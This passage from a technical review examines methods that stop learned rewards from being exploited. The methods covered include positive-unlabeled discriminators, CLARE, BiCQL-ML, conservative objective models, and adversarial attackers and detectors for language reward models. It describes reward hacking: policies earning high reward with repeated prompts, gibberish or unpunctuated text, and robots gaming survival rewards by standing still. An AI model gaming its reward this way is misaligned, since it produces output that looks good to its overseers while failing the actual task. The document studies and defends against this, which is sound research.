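Assuming too low a share is the milder error. If the true share $\eta_0$ exceeds the assumed share $\eta$, the best output on a success is $\eta/\eta_0$, or 0.56 for an assumed share of 0.5 and a true share of 0.9. Assuming too high a share creates false positives. Suppose the policy never succeeds, as at the start of training, while the assumed share is 0.5 and $\beta=0$. If the expert's states score 0.9 and all policy states get the same score, the limit on the difference requires that score to be at least 0.68.

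In the lifting task, a low $\eta$ made the classifier label nearly everything a failure, and a high $\eta$ made it label nearly everything a success. An $\eta$ of 0.5 gave the best policy. At that setting, the classifier correctly classified held-out demonstrations and failures throughout training, so the predicted false positives did not appear in that test set. By the end, it labeled about half of the policy's data as successes, which Xu and Denil describe as correct. But the loss pushes the classifier toward the assumed share of successes, so this result doesn't confirm that half of the data were successes.

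With the new loss, the imitation policy learned lifting faster than with an ordinary discriminator and came close to the expert. On stacking, it did much better than with the ordinary discriminator but stayed below the expert. All methods did well on the easier walking task.

### A test with a fixed reward network

Xu and Denil also applied the loss to a reward network trained once on states with known rewards. A second network $D$ estimates whether a state resembles those training states, and the policy receives

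$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases}r(s)&\text{if }D(s)>0.5\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training states are the positive examples for $D$, and the agent's experience is the unlabeled data. The method requires nonnegative rewards, because if good behavior earned −1 per step, a reward of zero in unfamiliar states would attract the policy to them.

This experiment gives more direct evidence of exploitation than imitation scores do, because it compared predicted with true episode rewards. On lifting, the reward network alone overestimated the reward, and adding a $D$ trained with all of the agent's states as negatives led to underestimates. The positive-unlabeled version had the smallest errors and the best policy. On stacking, its policy matched one trained on the true reward, while the version with all agent states as negatives stalled and then got worse. Taking the lowest prediction from several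 reward networks worked better than a single network at first on the walking task, but the policy later deteriorated.

The positive-unlabeled loss thus reduced exploitation while the reward network was frozen. But $D$ kept learning from the agent's visits, which is impossible offline. The reward network had also learned from true reward values at every stage of an earlier agent's training, and demonstrations contain much less information.

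### Unlabeled recordings in the offline setting

In offline learning, recordings of mixed quality can replace the policy's visits as negative samples. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) trains a reward network on a few demonstrations and many unlabeled episodes, then freezes it and uses it to label all the data. Only half of the unlabeled episodes are used to train the reward network, which makes memorization harder. An offline algorithm then learns the policy by imitating the recorded actions with higher estimated value.

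The table gives average returns on two tasks with a simulated arm. With "fixed labels", every demonstrated state gets a reward of 1 and every unlabeled state gets 0. A network that had memorized the data would output these same rewards.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all data | 103 | 210 |
| Fixed labels | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, unlabeled data as failures | 173 | 232 |
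| Learned reward, positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The corrected loss raised the return on both tasks, although the return on sliding was still only about two thirds of that achieved with the true reward. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5, which was probably too high if episodes are the right thing to count, because only about a quarter of the robot episodes were successful. An alternative correction, which prevents the network from using the first ten observations of an episode to distinguish demonstrations from other data, did about as well on sliding (224) but much worse on stacking (178).

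These scores measure imitation, and the offline algorithm again leaves the policy little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. When Żołna and colleagues instead ran an adversarial imitation method with an unrestricted policy learner on the fixed data, returns were close to zero, and they conclude that the offline algorithm is crucial. Wrong rewards, wrong value estimates or both may have caused the failure.

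### Rewards that are low off support without negatives

A reward can also be low outside the demonstrations without any negative samples. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, start with a network $f_\theta$ whose weights are random and never change. They train a second network $f_{\hat\theta}$ to reproduce its outputs on the expert's states and actions, and define the reward from the remaining error:

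$$L(s,a)=\|f_{\hat\theta}(s,a)-f_\theta(s,a)\|^2,\qquad r(s,a)=\exp(-\sigma L(s,a)).$$

On the expert's data the error is small and the reward is close to 1. Elsewhere the second network has not been trained to match the first, so the error tends to be larger. With $\sigma=10$, an error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.90, and an error of 1 gives less than 0.0001.

The straight-line behavior of ReLU networks, which made $1+x$ dangerous, helps here. Far from the data, both networks are linear along a ray, and so is their difference. Unless their slopes match exactly, the error grows without limit and the reward goes to zero. At moderate distances the two networks may still agree by accident, but only if all of their many outputs agree at once. A perfect optimizer might make the second network identical to the first, which would make the reward 1 everywhere, though Wang and colleagues did not see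 this with ordinary training.

The reward also cannot exceed 1, so if the expert scores 0.95, no unvisited state can score more than 0.05 higher. A policy may still find other states that score as well as the expert's.

This reward is fixed before the policy trains, so the 2019 experiments put it under optimization pressure. With four full demonstrations per task, policies trained against it did about as well as ordinary adversarial imitation on Hopper and Walker2d, better on Reacher and Ant, and worse on HalfCheetah. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they had to start from a cloned policy. In a driving simulator with one human demonstration, the car averaged a distance of 4,825 without a collision on a track of length 7,485, compared with 795 for adversarial imitation. The reward was near zero just before and during collisions, and a penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations helped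 discourage crashes. These results measure only true returns, so they don't test for exploitation of the learned reward.

### Robots that stand still

Blondé and colleagues later tested both the distillation reward and the positive-unlabeled discriminator on their usual simulated robots and thinned demonstrations. Neither produced expert behavior in any task. The distillation agents stopped improving early in every environment, and the positive-unlabeled agent stopped improving on Hopper at a return of about 1,000.

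They explain that these agents repeat the same mediocre actions until the time limit. Once an agent is fairly similar to the expert, the distillation reward is almost the same for everything it does, so it has no reason to improve. Because of survival bias, it then mainly learns to avoid falling. Suppose standing still earns 0.9 per step and running like the expert earns 1, with $\gamma=0.99$. Standing has a discounted return of 90. Running would return 100 if the robot never fell, but only 83 if it still falls once in 500 steps on average. If $\sigma$ were ten times larger, standing would earn 0.35 per step and return 35, so running would be better.

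The scale of the reward therefore matters a great deal. The original method uses a separate $\sigma$ for each task, with values spanning four orders of magnitude, but Blondé and colleagues replaced it with automatic rescaling. They also note that Xu and Denil developed the positive-unlabeled discriminator for images. A walking task has no clear division into success and failure, so the assumed share may fit it poorly.

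However, the original researchers found the same weakness in their method. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested it with every twentieth step of the demonstrations. It scored 1,057 on Hopper, 1,006 on Ant and about 0 on HalfCheetah. Hopper and Ant give one point for each of up to 1,000 steps that the robot stays upright, while HalfCheetah gives points only for movement, so robots that barely move would score about this much. An incentive to avoid falling can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because HalfCheetah episodes never end early, but a reward that is too flat near the demonstrations could explain all three results.

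### Multiplying the support score by a discriminator

To give the policy more guidance, the 2020 method multiplies the distillation reward by the discriminator's estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product is low whenever either factor is low. Near the demonstrations the distillation factor is close to 1, so the policy learns from differences in the discriminator's estimate. Adding the two terms would be less safe, because a wrongly high value of one would keep the sum high even when the other was correctly low. In preliminary experiments the sum did noticeably worse.

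The table shows the best of five training runs for each method, averaged over 50 episodes, with the reduced demonstrations.

| Robot | Distillation only | Discriminator, logarithmic reward | Discriminator, probability as reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 |
| Walker2d | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 |
| Ant | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 |
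| Humanoid | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 |

On Ant, most of the improvement came from replacing the logarithmic reward, which has no upper limit, with the probability itself. The support factor added another 763 points on Ant, and on Humanoid it removed the occasional falls that lowered the discriminator's average.

Wang and colleagues also tested the product on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They disabled the rule that ends an episode after a crash or a landing, so an agent could collect reward by hovering at the goal. The product scored 257, close to the human expert's 254. The two discriminator rewards scored 170 and −69 (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which reward), and distillation alone scored −39. Even with the product, policies switched between hovering and landing during training, while the discriminator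 was still learning from the states they visited.

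## Penalizing the states an optimizer seeks out

Adding noise to demonstrations produces negative samples near the expert's path, whether or not a policy would visit those states. An experimenter can instead search for inputs to which the current reward network assigns too high a reward. The training program optimizes against the current reward, collects the highest-scoring inputs, lowers their reward, and repeats. Retraining on the states a policy visits follows the same cycle but requires the real environment. Offline, the search has to use a learned model of the environment, the reward network's gradient, or text generated by a language model.

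### What the search adds

If the agent in the one-dimensional example cannot go past $x=5$, the first search against $1+x$ ends there, and later searches find any remaining peaks closer in. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the expert's state would not reach any of these points.

The advantage of searching over moving at random grows with the number of dimensions. If a reward has slope 1 in a space of 100 dimensions, a step of length 1 along the gradient raises it by 1. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.1, and half of these steps lower it.

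A very short search does little more than a gradient penalty. One ascent step moves the input from $x$ to $x+\eta\nabla r(x)$, where the reward is higher by about $\eta\|\nabla r(x)\|^2$. Lowering the reward at the new point and raising it at $x$ therefore flattens the slope at $x$, like a penalty with a target slope of zero. With a longer search, training also lowers the reward in the distant states where the search ends.

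The cycle corrects only the reward errors that its own search finds. An optimizer that starts elsewhere, runs longer or searches differently may find others, so testing the reward requires freezing it and running a new optimizer against it.

### How CLARE searches inside a learned model

CLARE, the 2023 method of Yue and colleagues, uses expert demonstrations together with "diverse" recordings of lower quality. It works as follows:

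1. Train seven neural networks on all the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a normal distribution over next states. Keep the five that predict held-out data best.
2. Give each recorded state-action pair a weight $\beta$ that depends on how uncertain these networks are about it.
3. Start simulated rollouts from recorded states and let the policy act for five steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each next state. Train the policy on the current reward for 10,000 updates.
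4. Update the reward network for five gradient steps, then return to step 3.

The reward update minimizes

$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta r]+Z\,\psi(r),$$

where $Z$ is one plus the average $\beta$. The first term lowers the reward on simulated pairs, and the next two raise it on recorded ones. The last term is the average of $r^2$ over recorded and simulated pairs, which keeps the reward from growing without limit.

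The minimum is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose all recordings come from the expert, every $\beta$ is zero, and there are equal numbers of recorded and simulated pairs. If a pair has probability $p_E$ in the expert's data and $p_S$ in the simulation, a perfectly flexible network would learn

$$r=\frac{p_E-p_S}{p_E+p_S}.$$

The reward is 1 where only the expert goes, −1 where only the simulated policy goes, and 0 where both go equally often. The loss adds no constraint on the reward where neither goes. CLARE also keeps simulated data from earlier rounds, so states that the policy no longer visits still count as negatives.

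The formula gives the reward that the loss pushes toward, but training probably stops well short of it. Yue and colleagues report convergence in about five to ten rounds, which at five steps per round is only 25 to 50 updates of the reward network.

### Weights for uncertain data

The uncertainty $c$ of a recorded pair is the largest spread that any of the five networks predicts for the next state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold $u$. Let $D$ be the number of recorded pairs and $D_E$ the number from the expert. Let $N'$ be the number of recorded pairs with $c\le u$, and $N''$ the number of expert pairs with $c>u$. Then

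$$\beta=\begin{cases}N''D/(N'D_E)&\text{if }c\le u,\\-D/D_E&\text{if }c>u\text{ and the pair is the expert's},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For an uncertain expert pair, the negative $\beta$ cancels the term that would have raised its reward. CLARE spreads the freed weight evenly over all the pairs that the model predicts confidently. Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 from a random policy, and the model confidently predicts 4,000 of the expert pairs and 2,000 of the random ones. Each confidently predicted expert pair then gets 7/6 of an expert pair's original weight, each confidently predicted random pair gets 1/6, and the remaining pairs get none. The method therefore rewards some random behavior only because its consequences are easy to predict.

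Only recorded pairs have these weights. The method lowers a simulated state's reward because the policy visited it, regardless of how certain the model is about it. If $u=1$, every $\beta$ is zero and the method becomes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning inside the learned model.

### What the theorem covers

Yue and colleagues derive the weights from a bound on how far a policy falls short of the expert. It assumes finitely many states and actions and true rewards between −1 and 1. With $J$ for the true return, scaled to an average per step, any stationary policy $\pi$ satisfies

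$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T,\hat T)\big]+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi,\tilde\rho_E)+2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde\rho_E,\rho_E).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first term measures the error of the model $\hat T$ where the policy goes in simulation. The second compares the policy's simulated visits with the recorded expert data, and the third compares those data with the expert's actual behavior.

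With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term multiplies the average model error by 198, so an error of 0.01 contributes 1.98. The gap can never exceed 2, so a bound this large rules out almost nothing. For continuous states, the distance between a finite dataset and the expert's continuous distribution is 1, so the third term alone equals 2. The theorem does not apply to continuous tasks and serves only as motivation for them.

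Yue and colleagues claim that CLARE provably alleviates reward extrapolation error, but the theorem supports a weaker claim. Its bound supports imitating the expert inside an accurate model. The learned reward does not appear in the bound, so the result does not cover a new policy later trained against the finished reward.

The weights come from minimizing the first two terms. Moving visits away from a recorded pair lowers their sum when the pair's model-error term exceeds the smallest one by more than 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, that gap is a difference in total variation of only about 0.01. It may be impossible for any policy to produce the resulting distribution, since a robot cannot finish a movement while skipping its poorly modeled middle. The true model error is unknown in practice, so CLARE uses the predicted spread and the threshold $u$ instead.

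### When the model is wrong outside the data

The learned dynamics model also has to extrapolate. In the one-dimensional example, the recordings lie between $x=-1$ and $x=0$, so they contain no steps to the right of the expert. If the model wrongly predicts that such steps end at $x=0.5$, the simulated policy never gets past that point. Training then lowers the reward at 0.5 but not at 5, which a real agent can still reach.

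The model can also predict states that no robot could reach. Training on negatives there is mostly wasted, although the network may generalize the low values to good states nearby. The model makes a worse error when it predicts that a clumsy action leads straight back to the expert's path. The action itself earns less reward because the expert never took it, but the predicted states that follow look like the expert's. The policy therefore learns that the mistake loses little reward, when the robot may actually fall.

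Short rollouts keep model errors from accumulating, but they also limit how far the negative samples get from the data. After five simulated steps, the policy is usually still close to some recorded state, whereas a real walking episode can last 1,000 steps. CLARE also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, which keeps it near the data regardless of the reward's values further away.

### CLARE's scores and ablations

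The table shows average true returns over seven training runs on D4RL data. The mixed dataset has 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 pairs from a random policy, and the other has 10,000 expert pairs. IQ-Learn is an offline method that learns an action value and derives the reward from it.

| Robot | CLARE, mixed | IQ-Learn, mixed | CLARE, expert only | IQ-Learn, expert only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
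| Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 | −247 | 3,940 | 375 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 124 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 10,749 |

CLARE imitates well from little data, especially when half of it is random. On HalfCheetah, it reached the expert's level only with far more data, 50,000 to 100,000 expert pairs plus 50,000 medium-quality pairs. Yue and colleagues chose $u$ for each dataset based on scores in the real environment, which a user with only recordings could not do.

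Without the weights, performance was worse and training was less stable. But the unweighted version still lowers the reward on simulated rollouts, so this comparison tests the effect of the weights, not the effect of lowering that reward. A second baseline kept the ordinary reward loss but trained the policy with COMBO, an offline algorithm that makes value estimates conservative. It barely learned, with returns below 50 on every robot when trained on expert data alone. Conservative value estimates evidently could not replace CLARE's procedure, though the two methods differ in more than the reward weights.

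Yue and colleagues also used the learned reward to train a fresh policy in the real environment with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. They describe the reward as highly instructive and training as more stable than with the true reward. This is a stronger result than in the online HalfCheetah test of perturbed demonstrations, where the policies did much worse than with the true reward. It is encouraging evidence that the reward can be reused, but they do not discuss how the learned return changed during training or whether a reward without the weights would have held up equally well. They also do not report a point at which the reward failed, so the experiment does not show how much optimization it can withstand.

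### BiCQL-ML makes the values conservative

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, uses neither a dynamics model nor a policy while learning the reward. The method alternates between two networks, one for the action value $Q$ and one for the reward. For recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$, the $Q$-network minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2+\alpha\Big(\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}-Q(s,a)\Big),$$

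with $V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. The second part, from an algorithm called conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of all actions and raises the value of the recorded one. The reward network then learns to output $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ at recorded transitions.

A short calculation shows where the reward gets its signal. If $\alpha=0$ and $Q$ fits perfectly, then $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ is just the old reward, and nothing changes. With $\alpha>0$ and one recorded action per state, setting the derivative to zero gives a new reward of

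$$r(s,a)+\alpha\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Each round therefore raises the reward of the recorded action until the policy implied by $Q$ almost always chooses it. No term lowers the reward of an unrecorded action. The $Q$ value of that action falls, but the reward network never trains on the action, so its reward depends on how the network extrapolates. In the one-dimensional example, $1+x$ and $1-|x|$ would again fit equally well.

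(It matters which recordings the reward is fitted to. The equation in the paper uses the whole dataset, which would raise rewards for poor actions too, whereas the pseudocode uses only the expert's part.)

Park proves that the method converges to a reward under which the expert is optimal, but the proof assumes a reward update that maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions for a fixed $Q$. Park notes that this likelihood has zero gradient with respect to the reward when $Q$ is fixed, so the algorithm uses the regression instead. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm that produced the results.

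To evaluate the reward, Park froze it and trained a new policy on it with SAC, which learns its own values instead of using the conservative ones. With one expert demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than behavioral cloning and two adversarial or distribution-matching methods on three of four MuJoCo robots. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, ValueDICE (one of those two methods) was slightly ahead. With ten demonstrations, BiCQL-ML matched or exceeded all three methods. The reported curves are averages over 42 random seeds.

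A fresh optimizer thus reached good true returns on a frozen reward, even though nothing had lowered that reward outside the data. Perhaps the network extrapolated harmlessly in these tasks, as large networks often do. But the comparisons don't include a version without the conservative penalty, so they don't show whether conservatism caused the result. They also omit returns under the learned reward, so they don't show how close the policies came to exploiting it.

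### Gradient ascent on recorded designs

Design problems are a cleaner test because they have no dynamics to model. An engineer trains a network $f$ to predict the measured scores $y$ of past designs $x$, then uses it to search for a better design. The predicted score serves as the learned reward. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, found that plain gradient ascent on $f$ soon leads to designs with high predicted scores but low true scores.

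Their remedy applies the cycle directly. At every training step, the program starts from recorded designs, takes 50 gradient-ascent steps on the current $f$, and collects the end points, whose distribution is $\mu$. It then minimizes

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

Penalizing the states an optimizer seeks out is easier with measured scores than in inverse reinforcement learning, because the scores fix what the network should predict on the data. Trabucco and colleagues prefer low predictions to smooth ones because smoothness may not help if the true score changes abruptly.

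With a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction over the designs the search finds provably does not exceed their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score and the network are both Lipschitz, that the network's Lipschitz constant is sufficiently larger than the true score's, and that training follows a simplified theory of wide networks. Individual predictions can still be too high. If the search finds two designs, and one's prediction is 3 too low while the other's is 2 too high, the bound holds, but an optimizer may pick the second.

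After training, they froze the network and ran the same 50-step ascent from the best recorded designs. The table gives the median true score of the 128 proposed designs, averaged over eight trials. The first three tasks involve materials and robot bodies, the fourth involves the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller, and the last two involve short DNA sequences.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
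|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Binding strength (TF Bind 8) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Ribosome loading (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain ascent ruined most designs, and the conservative model prevented much of the damage. On superconductors and binding strength, plain ascent found real improvements, but the conservative model lost about two thirds of the gain on binding strength and all of it on superconductors, where its median design scored slightly below the best recorded one.

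The researchers also varied the number of ascent steps on the frozen networks and tracked the true score. With the plain network, the score peaked and soon declined, while with the conservative one it stayed high over the steps they plotted. This is close to the right test for exploitation, because it increased the optimization pressure and changed only how the frozen network had been trained. However, the plots do not show the predicted score, so part of the stability may have come from the optimizer finding little room to increase it. The conservative network had also been trained against this same optimizer, so a different kind of search could still find errors.

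### Adversarial responses for language reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker earns

$$r_1(y)-\lambda r_2(y)$$

for a response $y$, where $r_1$ is the reward model under attack, $r_2$ is a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. It also has to keep $r_1$ above the average for ordinary responses, or else it gets a lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for responses that one model likes and the other strongly dislikes. The researchers pair each successful attack with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

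No person labels these responses, so the method relies on the second model to detect bad ones and misses any mistake that both reward models make. In a test that used a large model as the true reward, greater disagreement between the two reward models was closely associated with lower quality on the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70), but disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses (−0.05).

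The attacks exposed strange errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the model. Ordinary training against the reward, run for three times as many steps as gave the best policy, produced a clearly bad response with a high reward for only about 1 percent of test prompts, compared with 100 percent for the attacker.

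Bukharin and colleagues then trained new policies against the frozen reward models. With human-preference data, the policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. When a large model served as the true reward, the best score improved only slightly, but the later decline was much smaller. These results are direct evidence of less exploitation, but they show only that it was delayed, not that it was permanently prevented. The method takes about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

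They also compared their negatives with those of an earlier method, which uses randomly chosen responses to unrelated prompts. The random responses were a strong baseline, but training was much more stable with the attacker's responses. This supports choosing negatives that an optimizer would find.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses best-of-$n$ sampling as the search, which requires no training of an attacker. In each round, the method samples responses from a fixed language model and lowers the reward of the highest-reward response relative to a reference response. A second loss term trains the reward model to keep predicting the recorded human preferences. Best-of-$n$ is a mild search, since 64 samples give a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the fixed model.

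The finished reward nevertheless withstood a stronger optimizer. Xu and colleagues trained policies against it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, without any KL penalty. The policies moved far from the data and still wrote good summaries, which generally matched or beat those from leading alternatives. On a film-review task with a known true reward, they scored well above the other methods. With best-of-$n$ sampling as the optimizer, the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. The reward held up for one full training run without the usual KL penalty, but the experiments do not show how many more steps it would take to fail.

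In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) test whether a reward model that resists one attack also resists others. They train reward models against small spelling changes, word swaps chosen by gradient, shifts in the internal word representations, and inserted sentences. For the edits and insertions, the loss grows whenever the altered response scores higher than the original. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another, and training against a combination worked best. They report that reward models trained on the combination also reduced exploitation in new reinforcement learning runs. They note that Bukharin and colleagues had not tested their reward models against standard attacks, so one attacker's failure after two rounds may be weak evidence that another would fail.

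Another option is to keep the reward model frozen and train a separate detector for responses that exploit it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy to find errors in the reward model, and the detector learns to recognize the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activity. In a later training run, the detector reduces the reward of suspicious responses. A detector trained in one domain also helped suppress exploitation in others, so it had learned more than a list of known errors.

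### When the penalty goes too far

A search for high scores also finds states where a high score is correct. If training lowers those scores too, the policy can no longer improve on the recorded behavior. The effect can be seen in CLARE by varying $u$. Lower values of $u$ are more conservative. The table gives true returns with 10,000 expert pairs.

| Robot | $u=0.4$ | $u=0.6$ | $u=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
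| Walker2d | 4,675 | 4,958 | 4,742 |
| Hopper | 1,954 | 2,606 | 2,328 |
| Ant | 2,747 | 3,926 | 3,330 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,050 | 4,942 | 4,542 |

Yue and colleagues write that performance improves as $u$ falls, but across all their datasets the middle value was best in nine of twelve cases and the lowest value was best in the other three. A low threshold removes the reward from expert pairs that the model predicts poorly, and some of these may be movements the robot needs.

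In the language experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. They suspect that the attacker's responses are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. Xu and colleagues make a related objection to the KL penalty, which penalizes every policy that moves far from the data, including good ones. Their method limits pessimism by letting the reward model lower a response's score only as far as it can still fit the recorded preferences.

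The right penalty strength is hardest to choose offline, where nobody can measure the true return. Trabucco and colleagues avoid tuning each task separately by limiting how far the search may raise the average prediction above the average on the data. After rescaling the scores, they use a limit of 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for discrete ones. They report that a higher limit surprisingly made optimization more stable, even though it permits more optimistic predictions.
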